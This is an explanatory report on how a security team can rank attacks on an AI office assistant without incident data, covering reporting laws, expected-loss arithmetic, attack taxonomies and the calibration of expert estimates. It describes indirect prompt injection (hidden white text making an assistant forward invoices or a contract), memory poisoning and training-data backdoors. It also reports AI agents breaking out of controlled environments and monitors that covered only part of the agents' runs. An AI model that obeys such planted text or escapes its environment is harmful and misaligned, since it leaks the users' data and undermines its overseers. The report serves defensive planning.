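# Prioritizing AI security risks before incident data exist

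## Attacks on AI systems and why incident records are missing

Prioritizing AI security risks means deciding which attacks on an AI system to defend against first when there isn't enough money or staff to defend against them all. In older fields, this ranking can start from counts of past incidents. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down in a year, and a bank knows how many cards thieves copied last month. A team about to deploy a new kind of AI system has few such counts, so it must rank the attacks without a base rate, which is how often an event happens among comparable cases.

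In an invented example, a company plans to give its staff an office assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads email and shared documents, answers questions about them, sends messages and changes calendar entries. It is an AI agent, meaning it works towards a goal over many steps and uses other software to do so. The security team can complete only a few defensive tasks before launch.

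### The main kinds of attack

An attack class is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Five classes matter for a system like this one.

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. An attacker can type it in directly or, in the indirect form, hide it in content the model reads during its work, such as an email with a line of white text telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that the indirect form lets an attacker influence the agent without controlling it directly.

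Data poisoning corrupts the material a model learns from. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who alter training data or labels to make the model perform worse. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeted version, in which false training examples plant a backdoor that lets the attacker get the desired output once the model is in use.

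In a supply-chain compromise, attackers reach a system through a third-party component. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into two releases of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that sits between applications and AI models. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), they collected credentials from thousands of organizations through an official channel that most users trust.

Model theft is copying a model without the owner's consent. A thief can take the file of model weights, or query the model repeatedly and train a substitute on its answers. Theft could seriously harm the model's supplier but would do little harm to a company that rents the model for its office assistant.

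An attacker can misuse an agent's permissions without exploiting a flaw in its tools. If staff allow an assistant to send email, an attacker who gains influence over the assistant can use the same permission. If the agent acts with the full rights of the employee it serves, the attacker can reach whatever that employee can reach.

### How thin the records are

An incident is a recorded event in which an attack or failure caused real harm or exposure, not a test or demonstration. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases and collections in June 2024. The two largest held more than 1,000 entries each, but neither was specific to attacks on AI. The only collection they found with that focus held 32 incidents.

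The totals have grown since. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives a total of 6,173 for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that has run for eight years and accepts submissions from anyone. That total includes accidents and deliberate misuse of AI as well as attacks on AI systems. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 distinct threats to machine-learning systems, of which 55 came from research papers, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 26 from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the ATLAS case studies include realistic red-team exercises as well as real attacks, so not every ATLAS entry is an incident.

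Breach surveys do not supply the missing base rate either. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites IBM figures for 2026 in which incidents involving an organization's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches. A defender needs the number of incidents per deployment, but this share can rise simply because more organizations use AI. McGregor makes the same distinction with autonomous cars, which are becoming more common while each mile they drive becomes safer.

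Incident records may be scarce because attackers seldom use AI-specific methods. Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented incidents in operation, and they cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise because these are cheaper and more reliable. For some attack classes, this may be the whole explanation. But four other causes would also produce a thin record, and nobody can tell them apart from the record alone.

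### Four reasons for the gap

Attackers have had little time to target a new system, and incidents with older systems are a poor guide to its risks. For example, incidents with chatbots that give one reply to each message are weak evidence about an assistant that takes thirty steps and then sends an email. An agent also chooses its tools and data sources while it runs, so an incident may arise from conditions that never existed during development or testing.

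Some attacks go unnoticed. In ShadowRay, attackers ran their own jobs for seven months on other people's clusters of Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines. Colter and colleagues write that security scans did not check for the weakness because people were still disputing whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. The estimated cost of the hijacked machines and computing time was almost $1 billion. Agents make detection even harder. The text that misled an agent may exist only while the agent is running, and the EU's six-month minimum retention period for logs may expire before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

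Criminologists call the crimes missing from official statistics the dark figure. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that misbehave without an attacker. It notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two reported cases. Monitoring with gaps that large could miss attacks just as easily.

Victims who do notice an attack often have no duty to report it and no obvious place to send a report. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents in 2024. Two years later, Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, still found no security reporting standard for AI agents. Some reporting duties exist in late 2026, but most apply to particular companies or to severe harm. If a hidden instruction in an email made the office assistant send a draft contract to a competitor, no one might be required to report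 it.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure, but ordinarily not an assistant for mail and documents. Because a compromise that causes no harm does not trigger the duty, Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that many agent vulnerabilities fall outside it. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives its start date as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pustozerova and colleagues date Article 73 itself to August 2026, though they give the same later dates for the requirements on high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

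California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorized access to a model's weights or theft of them qualifies under its own heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other headings cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by the model. The leaked contract fits none of these headings. The state's portal also takes reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the reports are exempt from the public records law, so outside analysts can't get them.

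The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering the contract case. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A single reporting platform managed by ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, opened the same day, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the assistant's maker learned of the email trick and accepted that it was a vulnerability in the product, the maker would probably have to report it. The company that lost the contract does not have this duty, although data-protection law may require a notice if personal data leaked. Filings cover less than three months, which is too short a period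 to estimate a base rate.

Federal duties in the United States are less settled. A planned rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency expected to finish the rule in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but it was still pending on 4 September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). A presidential task force discussed national reporting standards for AI developers on 12 November, but *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (Campus Technology, 2026) mentions no new mandate. In October, three US agencies issued practices for responding to rogue-agent incidents, which include reporting but are voluntary (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response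 Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

The remaining source of incident data is voluntary sharing. MITRE launched a portal in September 2024 through which trusted contributors exchange anonymized incident data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares information about threats and vulnerabilities among AI developers but takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust concerns, liability and contractual limits among companies' reasons not to share information even when they have a way to do so. OpenAI and other firms often disclosed weeks or months late that their agents had broken out of controlled environments, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met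 Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

Public databases have the same gaps because they rely on media coverage. They miss unreported incidents and contain too many cases from large, English-speaking AI companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges about its own data. A contract leaked from a mid-sized firm would probably not appear in any of them.

Successful defences also reduce the number of recorded incidents. Suppose outsiders send the office assistant 400 emails with hidden instructions in a year, and a filter stops all but two. The incident log has two entries at most. If a manager concludes that the attack is rare and removes the filter, the company is exposed to all 400. The data should therefore include blocked attempts and near misses. *Deviant Machines* argues that an adequate reporting regime would count contained cases as well as failures. The company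 can count both in its own records from the first day, whatever the law requires of others.

### What a clean record still allows

Suppose the team finds 20 companies that have each run a similar assistant for a year, and none has recorded an incident of a given class. How high could the true rate still be? If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per deployment-year, the chance of seeing none in n deployment-years is e^(−λn). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper bound:

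e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 20 deployment-years without an incident, the bound is 0.15 incidents per deployment per year, or about one every seven years. At that rate, 200 deployments would average 30 incidents a year, but there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 20 deployment-years. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes 300 deployment-years without an incident, which a new kind of system will not have.

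The bound is an upper limit and should not be used as an estimate, because a true rate of 0.001 would also produce a clean record nearly every time. The calculation also does not show that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15, which would require a prior belief about the rate.

The figure depends on several assumptions. The 20 companies' risks must be independent, which they aren't if the companies share a supplier, since one compromised component could hit all of them at once. For such an attack, their 20 years may provide little more evidence than one year, and the bound for a single year is 3 incidents, which rules out almost nothing. The rate must also stay constant, though attackers may ignore a product until enough people use it. Finally, every deployment counted must face the attack in question. An assistant that never reads outside mail, for example, provides no evidence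 about instructions hidden in such mail.

The weakest assumption is that someone would have detected and reported any incident. If only a quarter of incidents are detected and reported, the effective record shrinks from 20 deployment-years to 5, and the upper bound rises to 0.6 incidents a year.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the bound doesn't help with ranking, because every attack class with the same clean record gets the same number. The team needs separate evidence on how often attackers will try, how often an attempt will succeed, and how much damage a success will do. Individual experts can help estimate all three, and their estimates are often the only evidence on how often attackers will try. A Delphi panel, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons in between, also helps estimate all three and shows how far the experts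 still disagree. Severity scores, which a fixed formula computes from rated properties of a weakness, help estimate the damage a success could do and, more roughly, how easy the attack is. Red-team results, which come from authorized attacks on the system, help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds under the conditions of the test.

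## Defining the attack classes and the quantity to estimate

How often attackers try, how often they succeed and what a success costs combine into a single quantity, the expected loss:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Expected loss is an average amount of money, so it puts frequent small losses and rare large ones on the same scale. If two attack classes don't overlap, their expected losses can also be added to get the expected loss from both, whereas adding their success rates or ranks gives a meaningless number.

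For the office assistant, which can also read web pages and edit files, the security team is considering three attack classes:

- A, hidden instructions: an attacker plants text in a mail or web page, and the assistant acts on it in the same session.
- B, a compromised tool package: an attacker slips malicious code into a software package that the assistant uses to reach its tools.
- C, poisoned memory: an attacker gets a false note into the memory that the assistant keeps between sessions, and the note misleads it later.

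The figures below are fictional, and a real team would put a wide range around each.

| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden instructions | 50 | 2% | 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B, compromised tool package | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| C, poisoned memory | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

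Sorting by success rate gives the order B, C, A. Sorting by the number of successes gives A, C, B, and sorting by expected loss gives B, A, C. A tester who has measured only success rates would fix C before A, and an analyst who counts successes in an incident log would leave B until last, even though both read their evidence correctly.

Class B has the highest expected loss even though it succeeds only about once in seven years. In most years the company would lose nothing to it, so it could easily conclude that Class A was the bigger problem.

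### Choices that fix the numbers

Each figure in the table depends on choices that the team should write down before asking anyone for an estimate.

The figures apply to one system and one decision, namely which defences to finish before launch. A change to the system can reorder the classes even if the attackers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the company removes the assistant's permission to send mail, so that a hidden instruction can only damage files, with a loss of $10,000 each time. Class A's expected loss then falls to $10,000, and it ranks below class C.

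The team also has to say whose losses count. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, observes in *Focus on high priority threats* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that much academic work on language-model security has dealt with model theft. Theft is a priority for the models' creators, but he notes that help with planning a mass shooting may matter more.

The time horizon affects the ranking only if the classes change at different speeds. If every rate stays constant, extending the horizon from one year to three triples every expected loss and the order stays the same. But suppose attempts of class A double each year, from 50 to 100 to 200. The expected loss over three years would then be $280,000 for A and $180,000 for B, so A would come first.

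Different attackers have different access. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a largely automated method for scoring the risk of attacks on machine-learning systems. A system's owner fills in a questionnaire about that system and one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because threat actors may differ in their capabilities, knowledge and aims. An employee of the company in the example could edit a shared document directly, without getting anything past a mail filter. If one expert pictures that employee and another pictures a stranger, their estimates will differ even if they agree about everything else.

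The unit of exposure is what the team counts attempts against, such as a deployment, an employee or a message. The table uses one deployment for one year. If the company doubled its staff, it would probably receive about twice as much mail with hidden instructions, and A's expected loss would rise to $80,000. The number of attempts for B would not change, because the whole company uses the same package. Anyone applying these figures to a company of a different size therefore needs to know which attempt rates grow with headcount.

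The factors must also use the same definition of an attempt. Here, an attempt of class A is one message or page that the assistant opens. Suppose the 50 attempts form five campaigns of ten messages each. If each message has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, a campaign has an 18% chance of at least one success. An analyst who multiplied the 50 messages by 18% would get nine successes a year instead of one. The factors must define success the same way too. If a tester records a success whenever the model obeys the planted text, but the $40,000 figure is for a confidential file leaving the company, the product is too high.

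### Methods, outcomes and weaknesses

A class can name a method of attack, an outcome or a weakness in the system. The best-known public list, a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, mixes all three. It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The August 2026 edition opens with prompt injection (a method), sensitive information disclosure (an outcome) and excessive agency (a weakness). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection is a route to several kinds of harm, including disclosure. Excessive agency means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should, so a manipulated output can do damage.

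When a hidden instruction makes an AI assistant email a draft contract to a competitor, the method is prompt injection, the outcome is disclosure, and the weakness is the assistant's ability to email files to anyone. If the team estimates these three entries separately and adds the results, it counts a single $40,000 loss as $120,000. The disclosure entry also covers cases with no attacker, such as a user typing personal data into a model that later reveals it to someone else. Defences against such leaks have little in common with defences against hidden instructions.

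Lawyers and insurers may care most about outcomes, and engineers repair weaknesses. The expected-loss formula works best with classes defined by method, because an attacker can attempt a method but not a weakness such as an excessive permission. Outcomes still determine the loss per success, and weaknesses affect both that loss and the chance of success. The assistant's permission to send mail is therefore part of the reason A costs $40,000, and it should not become a separate class D.

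Some attacks combine methods. For example, an attacker could use hidden instructions to write the false note into the assistant's memory. Under the definitions above, this event belongs to A if the damage happens in the same session and to C if it happens later through the memory. Another rule would work as well, provided each event counts once.

### How the public taxonomies draw the lines

In MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, tactics are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack and techniques are the ways of reaching them, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The catalogue had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025. This level of detail suits a defender who is reconstructing an attack. But one attack can involve a series of techniques, so a team that treated each technique as a class would count the same attack once for each technique.

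*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Its index groups attacks mainly by what they violate, so indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identifier each time. That is sensible in an index, but anyone who estimated a loss for each heading would count the attack three times. The index lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks on generative AI, so the malicious code in class B has no obvious entry. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because they consider that too dependent on context.

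Two OWASP lists apply to the office assistant. The list for language-model applications covers models used as components of other software, and a separate list, first published in December 2025, covers agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the two are complementary and that OWASP considers neither complete alone. Assessing an assistant that sends mail requires both, so hidden instructions appear twice, as prompt injection on the first list and as "agent goal hijack" on the second. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agent goal hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions.

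The schemes differ most clearly over class C:

| Scheme | What an entry names | Where poisoned memory falls |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) | A method, grouped by the attacker's goal | A sub-technique of its own, under "AI Agent Context Poisoning" |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Mostly a method, grouped by what it violates | No entry of its own in the index |
| OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | A method, an outcome or a weakness | Part of prompt injection |
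| OWASP list for agents | A method, an outcome or a weakness | An entry of its own, together with context poisoning |

### Splitting and merging classes

That difference can change which class comes first, even when two teams face the same attacks and hold the same estimates. A team that follows OWASP's list for language-model applications would merge A and C into one class with an expected loss of $65,000, ahead of B at $60,000. A team that follows OWASP's list for agents would keep A and C separate and put B first.

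Splitting a class can lower its rank. Suppose the team divides B into packages that handle mail and packages that read web pages, with $30,000 of expected loss each. A then ranks first, with $40,000. The total for all classes is still $125,000, but someone who wanted money for a favourite project could move it up the list by defining its class broadly.

A practical rule is to merge attacks that the same defence would stop and split those that need different defences. Comparing the defences themselves is even better, because the savings from each don't depend on how the team defines its classes. For example, a filter on incoming text would save $32,500 a year if it halved the losses from both A and C, and a delay before installing new package versions would save $30,000 a year if it halved the losses from B.

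The public schemes also change between editions. In April 2026 MITRE split the "Defense Evasion" tactic in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). OWASP dropped model theft as an entry in 2025, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Theft by cloning a model still falls within the 2026 definition of "unbounded consumption", which also covers attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. The 2026 edition also widened "system prompt leakage" into "hidden context exposure", which includes any background material that the model receives but the user does not see. A class's rank can therefore change between editions partly because its definition changed. A team that wants to compare its own rankings over time should keep a written definition of each class and note which edition it came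 from.

### Causes left off the list

The estimates also depend on which classes are missing from the list. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, for a car that fails to start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students divided 100 starting failures among the branches. Two more groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches.

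The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". The 29 students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%. Most of the missing branches' share went to the branches they could see, and the battery alone rose from 26% to 43%.

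Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. They gave "other problems" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues judge the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople, but the figures they report suggest a larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other problems", while students given the same tree moved 16%. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully.

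The experiment shows that a list changes people's estimates, but not which estimates were right, because it compared groups with one another and not with records of real breakdowns. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. By analogy, a security team with a short list may underestimate its total risk as well as misjudge each attack class's share of it.

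*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tests several explanations for the effect and attributes it mainly to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. Ambiguous causes or categories made the problem worse. An extra line for "all other attacks" is still useful, but people will probably underestimate that category. It may help to have each person list possible attacks alone before seeing anyone else's list.

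Shostack warns on the Shostack + Friends Blog against prioritizing threats before the search for them is complete. When people prioritize early, they favour the threats that come to mind first. They may stop looking once they have a few that seem important, or once the budget for fixes seems full, and they never return to the ones they passed over. He recommends treating what can go wrong and what to do about it as separate questions, and ranking threats only when answering the second.

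Shostack prefers structured methods to brainstorming for finding threats. One such method is to check a diagram of how data flows through the system against STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. For the office assistant, that would mean tracing incoming mail, web pages and code from package suppliers, notes written to and read from memory, and outgoing mail and edited files. A group that only asked how an outsider might attack could easily miss the memory, because no outsider connects to it directly. He doesn't claim that every structured method is good enough, since STRIDE is so general that it may be no better than brainstorming for threats specific to language models. He lists as an open research question how many more threats slower methods would find.

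### Borrowing a base rate

Once the team has defined the attack classes, it can look for a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. It should do this separately for each factor in the formula, because an older attack may be a good guide to one factor but not to the others.

The team can estimate the number of class A attempts from phishing, since the same people could send the same kind of mail for the same reasons. Suppose the company's staff received 2,000 phishing mails last year, and the team guesses that one in 50 such mails will soon carry instructions for an assistant. That gives 40 attempts. Mail records don't cover attempts made through web pages, so the team adds a separate guess of 10 for those. The one-in-50 guess is the weakest part of the calculation, and writing it down lets others challenge it.

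Phishing success rates are a poor guide to how often hidden instructions will succeed. Phishing works when a person clicks a link or gives away a password, whereas a hidden instruction works when a model obeys it. Years of staff training and better mail filters have shaped the phishing rate, but they may not do much against text that only a model will notice.

The analogy is closer for class B, since malicious code in a package runs much the same way in an AI assistant as in a payroll program. If the assistant depends on 25 packages, and attackers compromise one in 50 packages of that kind each year, the estimate is 0.5 attempts a year.

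Another approach is to take success rates from published research. Shapira and colleagues built a dataset of attacks from the academic literature, including how often each succeeded under various conditions. Their method, FRAME, retrieves the records relevant to a given attack and system and uses them to estimate the chance of success. In tests on six applications, its results closely matched experts' analysis. That makes it useful to a company without such experts, but it does not show that either FRAME or the experts would predict real incidents. Published success rates may be too high, because researchers have more reason to write up attacks that work. Research papers also can't be used to estimate how often real attackers will try, because the researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

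The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is of some help in estimating attempts because, since September 2025, it has labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. "Feasible" means that a technique worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that it worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. Only "realized" is direct evidence that attackers try the technique, and it is weak evidence of how often they try it, since one incident is enough for this label.

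An analogy can also give the right average loss but the wrong pattern of losses. Employees differ, so a phishing email that fools one may not fool the next. Copies of an assistant run the same model, so wording that works on one will probably work on all of them. Suppose all 50 class A attempts in a year use the same wording. If each independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 64% of years. If the copies all respond alike, there is a 98% chance that no attempt succeeds and a 2% chance that all 50 do. Both cases average one success a year, with an expected annual loss of $40,000. But when the copies respond alike, the company loses $2 million about once in 50 years, which a company used to phishing would not expect.

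## How accurate security experts' estimates are

Most figures in a ranking of new attacks come from someone's judgment, including the guess that one phishing email in 50 will soon carry instructions for an AI assistant. How far a team can rely on these figures depends on how well people with security experience estimate probabilities. Researchers have tested this several times, though seldom on attacks against AI systems.

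### Bias, noise and miscalibration

Suppose testers establish that 2% of class A attempts against the office assistant succeed. Two panels of five experts had estimated the figure beforehand:

| Panel | Estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5%, 6%, 6%, 6%, 7% | 6% |
| Y | 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5.3% | 2% |

Panel X is biased. Its members err in the same direction, and their average is three times too high. Panel Y has the right average but a lot of noise, which is unwanted scatter among people judging the same thing. Adding more experts of the same kind makes the average less noisy but doesn't reduce the bias.

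Both faults can make a ranking wrong. With 50 attempts a year and $40,000 per success, Panel X puts class A's expected loss at $120,000, twice that of class B. Panel Y's lowest estimate gives $4,000 and its highest gives $106,000, so class A would rank last or first depending on which expert the company asked. Bias can change the order only if it affects some classes more than others. For example, a bias that tripled every class's expected loss would not change the order.

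An expert is miscalibrated when their stated probabilities don't match how often the statements turn out to be true. Suppose an expert gives a 90% probability to each of ten statements and 10% to each of ten others, and seven of the first ten and three of the second ten are true. The expert is overconfident, because the stated probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. The estimates have no overall bias, because they average 50% and half the statements are true.

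A single outcome can't show how accurate an estimate is. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023) explain in *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* that a 15% estimate means the event happens 15% of the time in similar circumstances, so the estimate can be right whether or not the event happens this time. Only an estimate of 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single outcome. De Wit et al. doubt that anyone can check security estimates at all, because attacks vary too much to provide enough similar cases.

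The usual solution to this problem is to pool many different questions that received the same probability, but a small sample is still weak evidence of accuracy. If an expert assigns a 15% probability to each of 20 events, about three should happen if the estimates are accurate. But if the true probability is 30%, there is an 11% chance that three or fewer will happen.

### Noise and the conjunction fallacy among security professionals

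De Wit and colleagues surveyed 166 physical and cyber security professionals between September 2020 and February 2021. They had worked in security for about 18 years on average. The researchers recruited them through social media, conferences and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession.

The respondents imagined that they ran security at a private pharmaceutical company. About half of them estimated the likelihood that someone would extract intellectual property during the coming year. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 57.1% and a standard deviation of 26 points. A quarter of the answers were at or below 32.5%, and another quarter were at or above 80%.

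Some of that scatter probably comes from the question, which gave no details of the company's size, research or defences. A more precise question would reduce the scatter but not remove it, because one person may answer the same question differently on different days. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) mentions an evaluator who scored one vulnerability twice, with no new information, and got different results.

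The survey software randomly assigned the other respondents to read a more detailed version of the same case. The version for cyber professionals described suspected Chinese groups stealing COVID-19 research by spear phishing (sending messages tailored to the recipient). The version for physical security professionals described state-affiliated groups using insiders. Every such theft is also a theft of intellectual property, so the detailed event can't be more likely than the broader one. But respondents gave the detailed event a mean probability of 69.6%, which was 12.5 points higher than the mean for the broader event. Judging a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it is called the conjunction fallacy.

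This result is weaker than it looks because each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The detailed version also implied that the company did COVID-19 research, which made it an attractive target at the time. Respondents who would otherwise have pictured a less attractive target, such as a cough syrup maker, had good reason to give a higher estimate.

A second case, about ransomware for the cyber group and drug trafficking for the physical security group, showed no such effect. The mean estimates were 56.3% for the short version and 57.5% for the detailed one. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the two cases may have differed because the theft of vaccine research was more prominent in the news, or because some respondents stayed close to their first answer. They also note that one of the two groups gave estimates 5.8 points higher overall. Correcting for that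 gives an effect of about 7 points in both cases. However, the correction amounts to averaging the two effects, so it would make any two cases agree, and the match is not extra evidence.

In the third test, respondents read that their company was a front runner in developing a COVID-19 vaccine and had just discovered a serious attempt to steal information. They then chose the more likely of two statements: that an organized crime group had launched the attack, or that an organized crime group had launched it to get intellectual property related to COVID-19 research. The second statement is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but 74.5% of respondents chose it (58.8% of the physical security professionals and 81.6% of the cyber professionals).

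De Wit and colleagues think the longer statement matched the cyber group's experience, because theft of intellectual property was the top cyber threat that year. If so, knowing a field well can make the fallacy worse. Some respondents may instead have taken the shorter statement to mean a gang after something else, in which case their choice was not illogical.

Experts often learn about attacks on AI systems from vivid demonstrations. Suppose a questionnaire describes class A as "a competitor sends an email with white text that makes the assistant forward the last ten invoices" and class B as "a compromised tool package". The first description covers only a small part of class A, but experts may give it a higher probability than they would give the whole class. In the pharmaceutical case, the details raised the mean estimate by about a fifth. The same increase would take class A from $40,000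 to about $49,000, still below class B's $60,000, but it could reverse the order of two classes that were closer together. The effect could also be larger for rare events, because an estimate of 2% has room to double or triple, unlike one of 57%. The simplest precaution is to describe every class in equal detail and show any demonstrations after the experts have answered.

About two thirds of the survey's respondents felt confident in their likelihood estimates always or most of the time. A third said they had exact information only sometimes or never, but still felt confident at least half the time. Confidence rose slightly with experience, and more experienced people felt less need for further information. Since the cases had no known answers, these figures can't show how accurate anyone was.

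Experts may also pay little attention to likelihood. De Wit (2024) reports in *Security risk assessment* that only 34% of security professionals put likelihood among the ten most important aspects of a risk. An expert who gives a single overall rating may therefore be rating mainly the damage, which is a good reason to ask for separate estimates of attempts, chance of success and loss.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

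*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) used questions whose answers could be checked. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took the surveys at four military education institutions. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made more than 60,000 judgments.

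Statements that the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. For one judgment, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A 75% estimate for a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had relevant knowledge, but overconfidence cancelled out its value. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better by making every judgment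 less certain.

The officials also tended to accept whatever statement they were judging. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% on 244. A security team that asks "How likely is it that attackers will poison the assistant's memory?" may therefore get a higher estimate than if it asked how likely they are to leave the memory alone and subtracted the answer from 100%. To counter this, the team can ask half the experts one version and the rest the reverse, or ask each expert to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes.

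Brief training made officials' estimates slightly more accurate. A random subset of officials spent about two minutes on average reading a text which said that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read it had a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not, and almost all the improvement came from greater caution. But 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

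These were quick answers to survey questions, and careful professional analysis may err in different ways. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit to be underconfident. His own participants were even more overconfident about future events than about facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60% and a 10% judgment as closer to 40%. This advice suits his questions, where a fair share of the unlikely-looking statements were true, but it would be a serious mistake with rare attacks. Moving class A's chance of success from 2% to 40% would raise its expected loss from $40,000 to $800,000. The team should move an overconfident estimate of a rare event towards the base rate for similar events, if it can find one, rather than towards 50%.

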